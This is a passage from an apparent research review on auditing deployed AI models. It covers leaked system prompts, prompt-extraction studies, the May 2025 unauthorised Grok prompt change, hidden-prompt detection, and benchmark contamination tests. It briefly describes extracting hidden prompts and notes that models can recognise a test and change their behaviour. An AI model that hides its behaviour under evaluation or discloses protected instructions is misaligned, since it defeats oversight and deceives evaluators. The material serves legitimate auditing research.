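| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
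| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal matters and copyright | 2.1% |
| Protection against instructions hidden in outside text | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

The most forceful language was also mainly about operation. Of 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 concerned tools and 56 concerned harmful content. Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a leaked prompt is more like a configuration file than a statement of a company's values.

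The percentages are rough. In an automated check of 48 paragraphs, the program's label was right for 35, and for only four of six in each of the tool and safety categories. But even if a third of the words labelled as tool instructions were really safety rules, tool instructions would still be the larger category, at about 39% of words against 25% for safety rules.

The two studies are compatible because Lin and colleagues deliberately left out most of the operational text. Word counts also don't measure how much an instruction affects users, since a single sentence can determine whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI. Of the 407 files, 286 contained both instructions to be brief and instructions to be thorough. These may apply to different situations, but a reader can't tell from the text alone how a model will balance them.

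### Where the collections came from

Both studies took their prompts from community collections on GitHub, and most of these prompts are leaks or reconstructions. Lin and colleagues used six collections and Patsakis and colleagues used four. Three collections were used in both studies and supplied 47 of Lin and colleagues' 88 prompts, so the studies are not fully independent. Both probably over-represent products whose prompts are easy to obtain.

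To check authenticity, Lin and colleagues asked the collections' maintainers how they worked. The maintainers said that they obtained a prompt several times in separate sessions and checked that the text stayed the same. Lin and colleagues also compared texts attributed to the same product in different collections, using

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2M}{A+B}$$

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *A* and *B* are the lengths of the two texts. Of the 88 prompts, 50 had a counterpart in another collection. The overlap exceeded 70% for 22 of them and reached at least 99% for eight. The other 38 prompts had no counterpart, so their authenticity depends on the maintainers' own checks.

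Low overlap between two copies of a prompt does not prove that either is false. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6's prompt had 102,000 characters, and another, which included full descriptions of the tools, had 237,000. Even if the longer copy contained all of the shorter one, the overlap would be only 60% (twice the shared length divided by the combined length, or 204/339). High overlap can also mislead, because two collections may have copied the same leak.

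Patsakis and colleagues could better check the leaked prompts of five Claude models because Anthropic publishes system prompts in its release notes. They measured how many five-word sequences from the published text also appeared in the leaked file.

| Model | Published prompt (words) | Leaked file (words) | Published text found in the leaked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
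| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

Four of the five leaked files therefore contain most of the official text. This is good evidence that they include real material, although anyone assembling a leak could have copied the public part. The comparison can't verify the remaining words, about 17,000 per file on average, which deal mostly with tools.

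It also shows how a published prompt can mislead. Safety policy made up 34.5% of the published words and 8.9% of the leaked ones, which at the average lengths is about 1,060 words per published prompt and about 1,800 per leaked file. If the leaks are accurate, safety policy takes up a larger share of the published prompts because they omit tool instructions, not because they contain more safety rules.

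### The same fact in a different place

Neumann and colleagues tested whether models respond differently when information about the user appears in the system prompt rather than in the user's message (for example, "I am a socialist"). They used six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and 50 descriptions of people, covering race, religion, politics, health, union membership, sex and sexuality. Each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 kinds of user.

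A separate program scored how negative each description was. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the score when the model describes group *j* to audience *i*. The researchers took the difference between the highest and lowest scores for each group and averaged it over all *n* groups:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\max_i s_{ij} - \min_i s_{ij}\right)$$

If the model's description of centrists scores 0.5 for its most negative audience and 0.1 for its least negative, centrists contribute the difference, 0.4, to the average. The table shows how much higher this average was when the system prompt identified users than when users identified themselves.

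| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

The bias was higher when the description of the user was in the system prompt than when it was in a user message, except for GPT-4o mini, where there was almost no difference. When the system prompt called the user a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of protecting a status quo that exploits workers. It described centrists neutrally, as people who draw ideas from both left and right, when the user mentioned being a socialist in a message.

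The experiment does not show that position alone caused this, because the wording also differed. The system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. A model that adopts a socialist's view of centrists may be following that instruction. To isolate position, an evaluator would have to put identical sentences in both places. The measure also depends on the two most extreme of 50 audiences, so one odd answer can raise it considerably.

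A second experiment asked the models to rank four cases in each of 40 scenarios, such as deciding who should receive an organ transplant first. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which, when there are no ties, is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

In one scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt said the user was Black, and A, B, C, D when the user said so. Only one of the six pairs, B and C, changed order, so Kendall's τ between the two rankings is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Gemini also switched to slang when the system prompt stated the user's race.

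Stating the user's identity in the system prompt moved the rankings of five of the six models further from their rankings with no stated identity than stating it in the user's message did. But when the prompts only hinted at identity through habits and preferences, the larger models showed the opposite pattern. The evidence about decisions is therefore weaker than the evidence about descriptions. The models date from 2024, so these effect sizes may not apply to current models.

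Still, the results matter for product testing. If a company inserts a customer's profile into the system prompt, an evaluator who only types "I am a socialist" into the chat is testing how the model responds to a user's statement, not to a profile in the system prompt.

### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI said, in an explanation quoted by the news site VentureBeat, that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text was an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies.

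xAI attributed the behaviour to the prompt, not to any change in the model. If that is right, a test of the weights on 13 May would still have described the weights correctly the next day, but not the bot on X. An evaluator who used the API might have noticed nothing, since the change applied to the bot.

Outsiders cannot check this account. xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process but did not name the person responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The altered prompt never became public, as Kröger and Barkett (2025) point out in *Don't Change My View*, so nobody outside xAI can run the model with it to see whether it produces the same answers.

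Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes a similar incident in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that said Elon Musk and Donald Trump were spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promised round-the-clock monitoring. In July, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed another directive from the prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. People who read a published instruction may therefore not foresee its effect.

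### Published and recovered prompts

The company vouches for a published prompt, and a dated archive lets an evaluator match a text to the period of a test. But an evaluator who uses the previous release's prompt may be testing with a very different text. Successive published prompts for Claude Sonnet differed by an average of 1,319 words added or removed, according to Patsakis and colleagues, and recent ones are only about 3,000 words long.

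Publishing a system prompt doesn't prove that the company's servers use it, or that they add nothing to it. An evaluator can put the published prompt before their own questions in the API and compare the answers with the product's. If the answers differ, the published prompt may be incomplete, or the product may differ from the API in some other way.

Outsiders recover hidden system prompts by getting a model to disclose its instructions. The accuracy of a recovered prompt is hard to check because the original is usually secret. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between recovered texts as a substitute for comparison with the original. Software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The consistency score averages the similarity of embeddings between repeated attempts of the same kind and between attempts of different kinds.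 The paper counts a recovery as successful if the score is at least 0.7, and all 41 models tested met that standard.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers doesn't prove that they are correct. A model with no system prompt could give the same description of its trained habits every time. Of the 41 models, 11 (about 27%) named the wrong developer. Providers are unlikely to have written the wrong company into so many system prompts, so some of the recovered text probably didn't come from a system prompt.

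Zheng and colleagues could compare one recovered prompt, from a part of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, with a known copy. The similarity was 0.94. This is better evidence than consistency, but it covers only one prompt, from a product whose instructions users can find in the software on their own computers. Two long prompts can also score as nearly identical in meaning even if one says the model "may" discuss a subject and the other says it "may not".

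Recovered prompts are especially poor evidence of change over time. In one collection of leaked Claude prompts, successive versions differed by an average of 15,049 words added or removed, more than ten times the figure for the published Sonnet prompts. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the difference to inconsistent leaks, since one file may include tool descriptions that the next omits. They warn against treating such a series as a history of the product.

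### Counting the missing tokens

An evaluator can sometimes detect a hidden prompt without reading it by comparing the input token count the provider reports with the count expected for the request.

Suppose an evaluator sends a short message to an open-weight model. The message itself has 12 tokens, and the model's official chat template adds 8, so the request should use 20. The API reports 71:

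$$71 - 20 = 51$$

Suppose an API reports 71 input tokens for a request that should use 20. The difference suggests that the provider added 51 tokens, about the length of a brief customer-service instruction. An evaluator can check this by repeating the request and then sending a longer one. If a request that should use 120 tokens is reported as 171, the extra is again 51, which fits a fixed block of added text. If it is reported as 426, both counts are 3.55 times the expected number, so the provider may be counting tokens differently and may not have added anything.

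Nine of the 75 endpoints that Wang and colleagues checked for AgentProv reported the same number of extra tokens across several messages, each sent three times. Four endpoints reported 25, 12, 7 and 6 extra tokens, and the other five reported one each. Wang and colleagues treat all nine as signs of hidden prompts, but a single token is too little for a meaningful instruction and could come from a difference in formatting.

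Even the largest surplus, which came from an endpoint for Llama 3.2 3B, may not indicate hidden instructions. The official templates for recent Llama models insert a short passage with the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff date. Wang and colleagues excluded this passage from their expected counts because providers may leave it out. A provider that kept it would therefore show a surplus without having added any instructions of its own.

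The check can also miss a prompt if the provider leaves its own text out of the count, as Parikh's audit suggested can happen, or replaces the evaluator's system message with another of the same length. For many closed models, the evaluator doesn't know the template, so can't calculate the expected total. If requests go to several servers, the surplus may vary from call to call.

When the check works, it shows only the length of the hidden text. The 51 tokens could be a date and a greeting, a list of tools, or an instruction to favour the company's products.

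### Detecting a change from the answers

A change in what the product says is another indirect sign. To detect such changes, Kröger and Barkett adapted Levin and colleagues' test for whether someone else is using a company's system prompt. The evaluator asks several open-ended questions on a topic many times, then asks them again later. Software turns each answer into an embedding and averages the embeddings from each date. The test measures how similar the two averages are and, like Gao and colleagues' test, shuffles the answers to allow for chance.

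In the experiments, both batches came from the same model, but in most pairs the researchers changed the system prompt between them. Some of the new prompts told the model to hold a religious belief. Others told it to believe a particular conspiracy theory but not to say so.

| Change to the system prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
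| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Religious belief added to Grok 4's published prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy results are encouraging because the test used general political questions that did not mention the theory. But most of the prompts were short, so each new instruction made up a large part of the text. The Grok experiment used a realistic long prompt but only one altered version of it. All 37 detections were therefore of the same altered prompt, and they do not show that the test would catch other changes.

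Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that the test is too sensitive to harmless differences. According to Levin and colleagues, even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable change. On a live product, new weights could also trigger an alarm. The evaluator needs answers from before the change, and a prompt that was biased from the first day would pass every later comparison. This kind of monitoring might have shown when Grok's answers changed in May 2025, but it couldn't have established who changed the prompt or what the new prompt contained.

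### Reporting a range

An evaluator who can't discover the system prompt can measure how much the result depends on it. They choose a set *S* of plausible prompts, repeat the whole test with each one, and report the lowest and highest rates:

$$\left[\min_{s\in S} r(s),\ \max_{s\in S} r(s)\right]$$

Here *r*(*s*) is the rate of the behaviour under prompt *s*. Suppose an evaluator sends 300 dangerous requests to a model through its API with each of five system prompts. The results below are invented.

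| System prompt supplied by the evaluator | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 300 | 2% |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 9 of 300 | 3% |
| The provider's published chat prompt | 3 of 300 | 1% |
| A customer-service prompt | 15 of 300 | 5% |
| A companion-app prompt that relaxes content rules | 36 of 300 | 12% |

The evaluator should report a range of 1% to 12% under these five prompts and publish the prompts in full. The prompts should reflect the products at issue and include some that could make the behaviour worse. The collections described above are a useful source even if some of their texts are inaccurate, because a prompt only has to be plausible to be worth testing.

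The range across five tested system prompts doesn't limit what an untested prompt could do. A sixth might produce a rate of 40%. Adding prompts can widen the range but never narrow it, so five very similar prompts will give a reassuringly narrow range. Evaluators may also have no reason to test a relevant prompt. For example, before 14 May 2025, an evaluator testing Grok would have had no particular reason to include an instruction about South Africa.

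The provider's instructions also remain in place throughout the test, so the row marked "None" means only that the evaluator added nothing. If a hidden line from the provider tells the model to refuse chemistry questions, it may lower all five rates, and they could all rise if the provider removes it.

Testing several prompts also weakens the statistical claim for each one. With no failures in 300 independent trials under a single prompt, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. An evaluator who finds no failures under any of ten prompts, and wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold together, can allow each a 0.5% chance of error. The bound for each prompt is then

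$$1 - 0.005^{1/300} \approx 1.75\%$$

An evaluator could make a broader claim by drawing 59 prompts at random from all the products built on a model and measuring each rate exactly. The highest rate would then, with 95% confidence, be at least as high as the rates for 95% of those products, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Leaked collections don't allow this calculation, since they are not random samples. Even a valid sample would put no limit on the rates for the remaining 5%, which might include the most harmful product.

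### The case for secrecy and the replies

Providers have two main reasons to keep system prompts private. Attackers can use the text to work out how to get around a product's rules, and competitors can copy the product's design. Lin and colleagues accept both reasons as partly legitimate.

The prompts give some support to the commercial worry. Instructions for tools take up most of the text and may have taken a lot of engineering work. Patsakis and colleagues found that half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy also appeared in the prompt for Cline, another coding assistant. Browser assistants from Anthropic and Perplexity had a 40% overlap on the same measure, although the texts can't show whether one company copied the other or both followed a common convention.

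This argument is much weaker for instructions that tell a chatbot how to treat its users. Anthropic and xAI publish such instructions and still sell their products. A company could publish its rules on honesty, political subjects and refusals while keeping its tool instructions private. This would leave some gaps, because tool instructions can also affect users, for example by telling an agent to delete files without asking.

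These collections suggest that many prompts do not stay secret. More than half of the companies in Patsakis and colleagues' sample of representative prompts used at least one defence against hostile instructions, most often just an order not to disclose the prompt, but their prompts are in the collection anyway. Secrecy may still slow some attackers down, but a provider can't safely rely on it. Secrecy also puts honest evaluators at a disadvantage, since they may have to work from a leaked prompt that may not be authentic.

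In a survey cited by Lin and colleagues, nearly 90% of users wanted more transparency about system prompts. Without it, someone talking to a companion chatbot can't easily discover that the chatbot has instructions to keep the conversation going.

Lin and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers would confidentially submit their prompts to independent auditors before release. The auditors would check them against common standards for safety, fairness, manipulation and conflicts of interest, and the public would learn whether the product had passed. This would protect trade secrets and give auditors the actual prompts instead of recovered versions.

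An outside review before release would cover only the prompt text submitted at that time, so it would have missed the May 2025 change to Grok, which also bypassed xAI's own review. Auditors would need to see later changes, including emergency ones. They would also need every layer of the prompt, since a deployer can submit only its own and may never have seen the model developer's. They would have to run the product with the complete prompt as well as read it, because neither study of collected prompts measured whether the models obeyed them.

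## Hidden training data and contaminated tests

An evaluator who knew the full system prompt and the exact snapshot still would not know what the model was trained on. Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. If a model scores 90% on a public maths test that was in its training data, the evaluator can't conclude that it would solve about 90% of similar problems. Public tests are especially exposed because developers take much of their training text from the web, where people post the questions and discuss the solutions. Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, and a legal duty to summarise that data helps only if the summary covers individual tests.

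### What the model may have seen

Developers often look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words that also appear in a test. This catches exact copies, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) explains in a review of earlier work that the search can miss paraphrased questions and datasets derived from the test. A translated copy, the subject of *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), may share no strings with the original.

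Near-copies of test questions are common in training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many questions with the same meaning as test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had tried hard to filter them out. In controlled experiments, training on such duplicates raised accuracy on the reasoning test MuSR by up to 22 percentage points, while a control test didn't improve. With MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the gains carried over to a second programming test, so the benefit of training on near-copies isn't always limited to the copied test.

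The paper recommends reporting a control test from the same field next to each main test. An evaluator with only API access can compare two snapshots of a model this way. If the newer snapshot gains 15 points on a famous test and none on the control, it has probably not improved much in general.

A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble a test without using any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) that this distorts comparisons between models, though they don't regard it as cheating. Among 56 models that had not been through post-training, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, than older models trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers trained every model on the same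 practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K, both gaps shrank to about half a point.

Memorised questions probably don't explain the MMLU gap. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage in the original format but gained one when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice questions in general. An evaluator who can only send queries can't correct for this, because they can't give every model the same practice with such questions.

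Each kind of exposure undermines a different conclusion:

| What the training data contained | Conclusion that fails | Conclusion that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, word for word, without answers | "These questions were new to the model" | "The model worked out the answers" |
| Answers or worked solutions | "The model worked out the answers" | "The model can give a user these answers" |
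| Paraphrases or close variants | "The model is good at this whole kind of task" | "The model can solve problems very like these" |
| Practice on tasks that resemble the test | "Model A has more general ability than model B" | "The model can solve new problems in this format" |

Contamination may not matter much in an audit of dangerous knowledge, because a model that recites a toxin recipe from memory still gives the user the recipe. Tests of refusal are more vulnerable. If post-training included the prompts of a public safety test, each paired with a refusal, a 99% refusal rate on that test is weak evidence that the model would refuse the same requests worded differently. A model can also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, even if it has never seen the questions.

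### Does the model prefer the published order?

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test, with a known false-alarm rate, for exact copies of a dataset in a model's training data. It applies to datasets that are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the items would have been equally likely. A model that never saw such a dataset should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders, but a model trained on the published file might, because it may have learned which question follows which.

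The evaluator joins all the questions into one long text in the published order and obtains the log-probability that the model gives to that text, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. They then shuffle the questions *m* times and do the same for each shuffled version. If ℓ₀ is the log-probability of the published order and ℓ₁ to ℓₘ are those of the shuffled ones, the p-value is

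$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : \ell_j > \ell_0\}}{m+1}$$

where # means "the number of". Suppose the evaluator makes 99 shuffles, and the published order gets a higher log-probability than all of them. No shuffle beats it, so *p* is (1 + 0)/(99 + 1), or 0.01. The reasoning is that an uncontaminated model would be equally likely to put the published order in any of the 100 places, so it would put it first only 1% of the time. If four shuffles had beaten the published order, *p* would have been 0.05.

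With 99 shuffles, *p* can never be lower than 0.01, however strongly the model prefers the published order. An evaluator who checks 50 datasets needs stronger evidence than that, because chance alone would produce a *p* of 0.01 or less in about 40% of such batches. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the dataset into *r* blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffle only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. A *t*-test then checks whether the average difference, *s̄*, is above zero:

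$$t = \frac{\bar{s}}{\mathrm{sd}(s)/\sqrt{r}}$$

If 50 blocks have an average difference of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2, *t* is about 2.8 and *p* is about 0.003. If the differences vary less between blocks, *p* can be far smaller with the same number of shuffles.

To find out how much exposure the test can detect, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The block version gave *p*-values below one in ten billion for all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times, but missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, the test began to detect sets reliably at about four copies.

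Oren and colleagues then checked four public models against eight well-known benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest *p*-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on one version of ARC. With about 30 comparisons, a value that low would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and they treat the result as borderline.

The test's false-alarm rate holds only if the order of the benchmark's examples is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test also flagged control models that couldn't have trained on them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports contamination in almost all the small open models it tested on multilingual benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, XQUAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If the published file groups questions by paragraph, any model would assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one, even if it had never seen the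 file.

A negative result also doesn't rule out contamination, because the test only detects whether the model memorized an exact file. It would miss paraphrases, translations and copies that the developer shuffled before training.

The main obstacle for an outside auditor is that the test needs log-probabilities for text the evaluator supplies. Many closed APIs return none, and others return them only for text the model generates. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) reports that log-probabilities of generated tokens were available from GPT-4.1 mini but not from GPT-5-Chat. Estimating the probabilities from repeated answers would be prohibitively expensive. For 1,000 questions of 50 tokens each, 100 samples per token would take 5 million requests for one order, and 500 million for the published order and 99 shuffles. An evaluator who receives only text therefore can't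 use the method, although Oren and colleagues call it black-box because it needs no access to the weights.

### Asking the model to finish the question

In a completion test, which needs only text, the evaluator sends the model the first part of a test question, asks it to continue, and compares the continuation with the real ending. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version that measures the longest series of words appearing in the same order in both texts. If the real ending is "How many apples does she have left" and the model writes "How many apples are left", four of the real ending's seven words match.

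That example also shows a weakness of the method, since anyone who has read a few school maths problems could guess most of the ending. A match is convincing only if the text is long and contains details that are hard to guess, such as an odd name, an exact line number or a misprint. Failure to complete a question is much weaker evidence that the model never trained on it, because training can improve a model's answers without enabling it to recite the question.

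### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods give each text a score and treat high-scoring texts as likely members. The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to the text. A method called Zlib divides this score by the text's compressed size, because repetitive text is predictable for any model. Researchers judge a method by its AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

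Yi and Li developed a method, SimMIA, for APIs that return only text. It gives the model the start of a passage and asks several times for the next word, then measures how close in meaning the suggestions are to the real word. It does this for every word in the passage. It then repeats the process with a prefix *P*, made of several passages that the model is unlikely to have seen, in front of the text. If *s* is the average closeness for a word, the score of a passage with *L* words is

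$$\text{score}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{s(x_i \mid P, x_{<i})}{s(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

where *x*ᵢ is the real word and *x*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the words before it. The idea is that the prefix disrupts the model's memory of a familiar passage. If closeness falls from 0.8 to 0.6 at every word, the score is −0.75. If an unfamiliar passage falls only from 0.60 to 0.57, its score is −0.95, which is lower.

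On short Wikipedia passages, the better of two versions of SimMIA had an AUC of 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.90 for GPT-5-Chat. These scores may overstate how well it detects training data, because the supposed training texts were about events from 2015 and 2016, while the unseen texts were about events from March to September 2025. A model could find the older passages easier to predict because it had read about those events in newspapers, even if it had never seen the Wikipedia pages. The prefix makes this problem worse, because it is the same kind of 2025 text as the unseen group and may help the model predict other 2025 text.

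Researchers had already found this flaw. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared Wikipedia text held out of training with Wikipedia text from after 2023. The model had trained on neither, but the membership tests still separated them, so the tests were detecting the date. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets used to evaluate membership inference and found strong differences in all six between texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. A simple word-counting classifier could exploit those differences without querying any language model.

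Matching the dates may not be enough. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that small differences in how researchers collect the two groups can also make them distinguishable, and that groups that look alike on average may still differ in their most unusual texts. One improvement is to compare versions of the same Wikipedia article from before and after a cutoff date, as in a dataset used in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026). Yi and Li instead followed the design of WikiMIA-24, which *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) had warned was likely to have the date problem. Their main experiments include no word-counting classifier for comparison.

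The most careful recent test used open models, where researchers can check whether a text was in the training data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) paired texts from OLMo 2's published training data with unseen texts from the same kinds of source. They matched the two groups on word frequencies and, where they could, on date and quality. They also checked that a word-counting classifier could not tell the groups apart better than chance. Of 18 membership inference methods, the best two had an AUC of only 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. One of them was Zlib, which is among the oldest and simplest methods. Two methods that rely on prompting the model, including one that asks it to complete a text, averaged 0.49.

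When the researchers stopped matching the groups, the AUC of individual methods changed by up to 0.42. On web pages about maths, Zlib's AUC fell by 0.31, while the simple probability score's AUC rose by 0.29. An unmatched comparison can therefore make a method look better or worse than it is.

These results give further reason to doubt the figures for closed models. SimMIA takes its prefix step from an earlier method, ReCaLL. In Yi and Li's experiment, ReCaLL had an AUC of 0.96 on one open model and 0.91 on another, but on the matched texts in OLMo-Detect, its AUC averaged 0.46. Because the models and texts differ, the lower score doesn't prove that dates explain SimMIA's success, but SimMIA needs a test on matched texts before an auditor relies on it.

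*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives two reasons why it is hard to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Developers train on enormous datasets and often show the model each text only once, which leaves little trace. Unseen texts also share many phrases with training texts, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

But one of the exceptions matters to auditors. The table below shows the average AUC of the eight most effective methods in OLMo-Detect for several kinds of text.

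| Training text | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| GSM8K problems, in post-training | 0.90 |
| GSM8K problems, in an earlier stage of training | 0.88 |
| Problems from MATH, a harder maths test, in post-training | 0.74 |
| General web pages | 0.62 |
| Stack Overflow, a programming forum | 0.61 |
| Web pages about maths | 0.57 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 |

Problems written for a maths dataset were much easier to detect than other text, and Shi and colleagues found that repetition in the training data didn't explain this. An auditor with log-probabilities and a set of matched, unseen problems might therefore have a good chance of detecting this kind of contamination, but closed APIs usually don't return log-probabilities.

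### Writing a new test

An evaluator who can't find out whether a model was trained on a test's questions can ask new ones. If the new test is equally hard and the model does much worse on it, familiarity with the old questions probably raised the old score.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares GSM8K with a new test called GSM1k. Human writers at Scale AI wrote 2,108 new problems, and 1,205 remained after checks for errors and a comparison of the size of the answers. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, and so from before GSM8K was published, did about equally well on both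 tests.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, a set of new problems, than on GSM8K. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both sets. Small gaps are hard to interpret because, with tests of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3 points in either direction for a model that scores around 80%.

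Models that gave GSM8K's questions a higher probability also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some had partly memorised the test. However, Oren and colleagues had found no evidence that Mistral-7B gave the questions a higher probability in their published order (*p* = 0.51). The results are compatible because the model could have trained on paraphrases, a shuffled copy or similar practice problems.

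Equal scores on both tests don't prove that a model never saw the old one. A strong model may solve old and new problems alike, even if it has memorised some of the answers. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for Mistral Large, the company's largest model and the only Mistral model without a gap, because they doubt that the company took special care to keep the test out of the training data for that model alone. A model with a gap may still be able to reason. Phi-2 lost 6% on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

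Evaluators can avoid writing some of the new questions themselves by using material that appeared after the model's training ended, such as recent exams or newly reported software bugs. These questions stop being useful as providers replace old models with ones trained on later data. Yi and Li give the example of a dataset with material up to March 2024. By the time of their experiments, the oldest Gemini model still available had a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. An evaluator using an API also has to trust that the stated cutoff is correct and that the API is serving the named snapshot. A lower score on recent questions may mean only that they are harder, so the evaluator needs people or older models to attempt both the old and new sets, as Zhang and colleagues arranged.

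A program can also generate questions, for example by putting new numbers into a maths problem each time. This takes little effort, but the questions cover only a small part of what a good test should contain, and a model could learn the template.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

By 2026, contamination had become a problem for SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of programming. It consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a real bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two separate problems with the benchmark.

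The first problem is that models may have seen the test tasks during training. For every task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Given only a task's identification number, the Gemini model supplied the corrected line of code and its location in the file. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, the kind of long, unguessable match that makes a completion test convincing.

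GPT-5 had the correct fixes when it questioned the models, so it could have revealed some of them. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The report doesn't give the share of tasks that each model had seen, so nobody can use it to correct a score. The models may have learned the fixes from the projects' public code rather than from the benchmark, but either source would give them the answers.

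The second problem, faulty test cases, is unrelated to training data. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the hidden tests required details that were missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and another 5.1% had other faults.

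The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were hard to pass, and not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, though the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose may also include faulty ones. If a model without inside knowledge could pass none of the 82, it could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

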